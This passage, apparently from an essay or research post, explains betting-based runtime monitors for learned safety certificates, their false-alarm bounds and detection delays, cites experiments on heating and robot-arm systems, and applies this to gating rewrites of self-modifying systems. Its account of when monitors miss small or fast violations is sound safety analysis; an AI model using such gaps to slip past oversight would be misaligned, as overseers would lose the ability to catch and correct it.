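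The monitor bets imaginary money, starting with 1 unit. Before each step, it uses past observations to choose a stake λ between 0 and 1. After the step, it calculates a score W, which is positive if B rose by more than the certificate allows on average and negative if it rose by less. W is scaled so that it is never below −1. The monitor multiplies its money by 1 + λW.

If the certificate's condition holds, the expected value of W is at most zero at every step, so no betting strategy can make money on average. The monitor's money is then a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative. The same bound that limits the chance of failure also limits the chance that this money ever reaches 20 to at most 1/20. A monitor that sounds an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of giving a false alarm, even if it runs forever.

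Suppose a robot moves one centimetre towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back one centimetre with probability 1/4. B is its distance from the target, which should fall by half a centimetre per step on average. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. With a stake of 1/2, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the expected factor is exactly 1. If a slope raises the chance of slipping to 1/2, the money typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If the chance rises only to 0.3, this takes about 470 steps even with the best fixed stake.

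In the experiments, the monitors also took a long time to detect small violations, or missed them. One certificate was for a building's heating system, and the researchers ran each altered version 50 times. When the heating lost 12% of its power, the best monitor detected the problem in every run, after a median of 732 observations. With a loss of 8%, it needed 3,043. This monitor gave more weight to past observations from similar states, while monitors that weighted all observations equally or favoured recent ones detected neither fault in any run. In another system, a 5% loss of control violated the condition at every step, but each monitor missed it in more than half of the runs. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate is valid.

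This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that a change of context invalidates a statistical guarantee. The limit on false alarms doesn't require independent observations or a constant environment, because the condition under test applies separately to each step. If a new context makes B rise on average, the monitor may detect the rise. But it can do so only after the system has entered that context, and it can't show that the certificate will hold in the next one.

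Giacobbe and colleagues guarantee detection if a violation lasts long enough. Suppose the average score is at least 0.01, no score exceeds 1, and the monitor still has its initial money and uses a suitable constant stake. The guarantee then requires about 480,000 observations for a 95% chance of an alarm. That may be acceptable for a robot that takes a hundred steps a second, but the guarantee doesn't help with rewrites if, as Christiano expects, only tens of them matter.

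### Alarms that come after the damage

Cao, Wu and colleagues use a similar betting game in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (October 2026). They stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate's condition, not a forecast that the system will become unsafe. In one simulated system, the certificate was wrong and 47% of the runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe region.

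The opposite happened with a robot arm controlled by a learned model. The researchers introduced faults, such as reversing the direction of the arm's movements, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs became unsafe. When each alarm triggered a protective stop, the number fell to 19. In one run, the alarm came at step 154, and without a stop the arm left the box at step 206. But under some faults the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

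The researchers reduced the number of unsafe runs to 19 by making the monitor more sensitive early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With the limit at 10%, 40 runs became unsafe. The stops also didn't help the arm finish its task, which it did in only 6.7% of the faulty runs without them and 5.6% with them.

For a self-modifying system, the monitor may have to start a new test whenever a rewrite brings a new certificate. Each test adds its own risk of a false alarm, so the sum of these risks must also be finite. Cao and colleagues, for example, suggest halving the permitted risk with each new test. If the total is 5%, the monitor for the twentieth version can raise an alarm only when its money reaches about 21 million, whereas a single test at 5% would need only 20. Because the money grows by multiplication, it takes between five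 and six times as long to reach the higher level under a steady violation.

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on the margin as well as the monitor. If detection takes 732 steps and the system starts with a margin of 6, it must lose less than about 0.008 per step on average to have any margin left when the alarm sounds. If a single rewrite would use up the whole margin, an alarm would come too late, so the gate has to block that rewrite before it takes effect.
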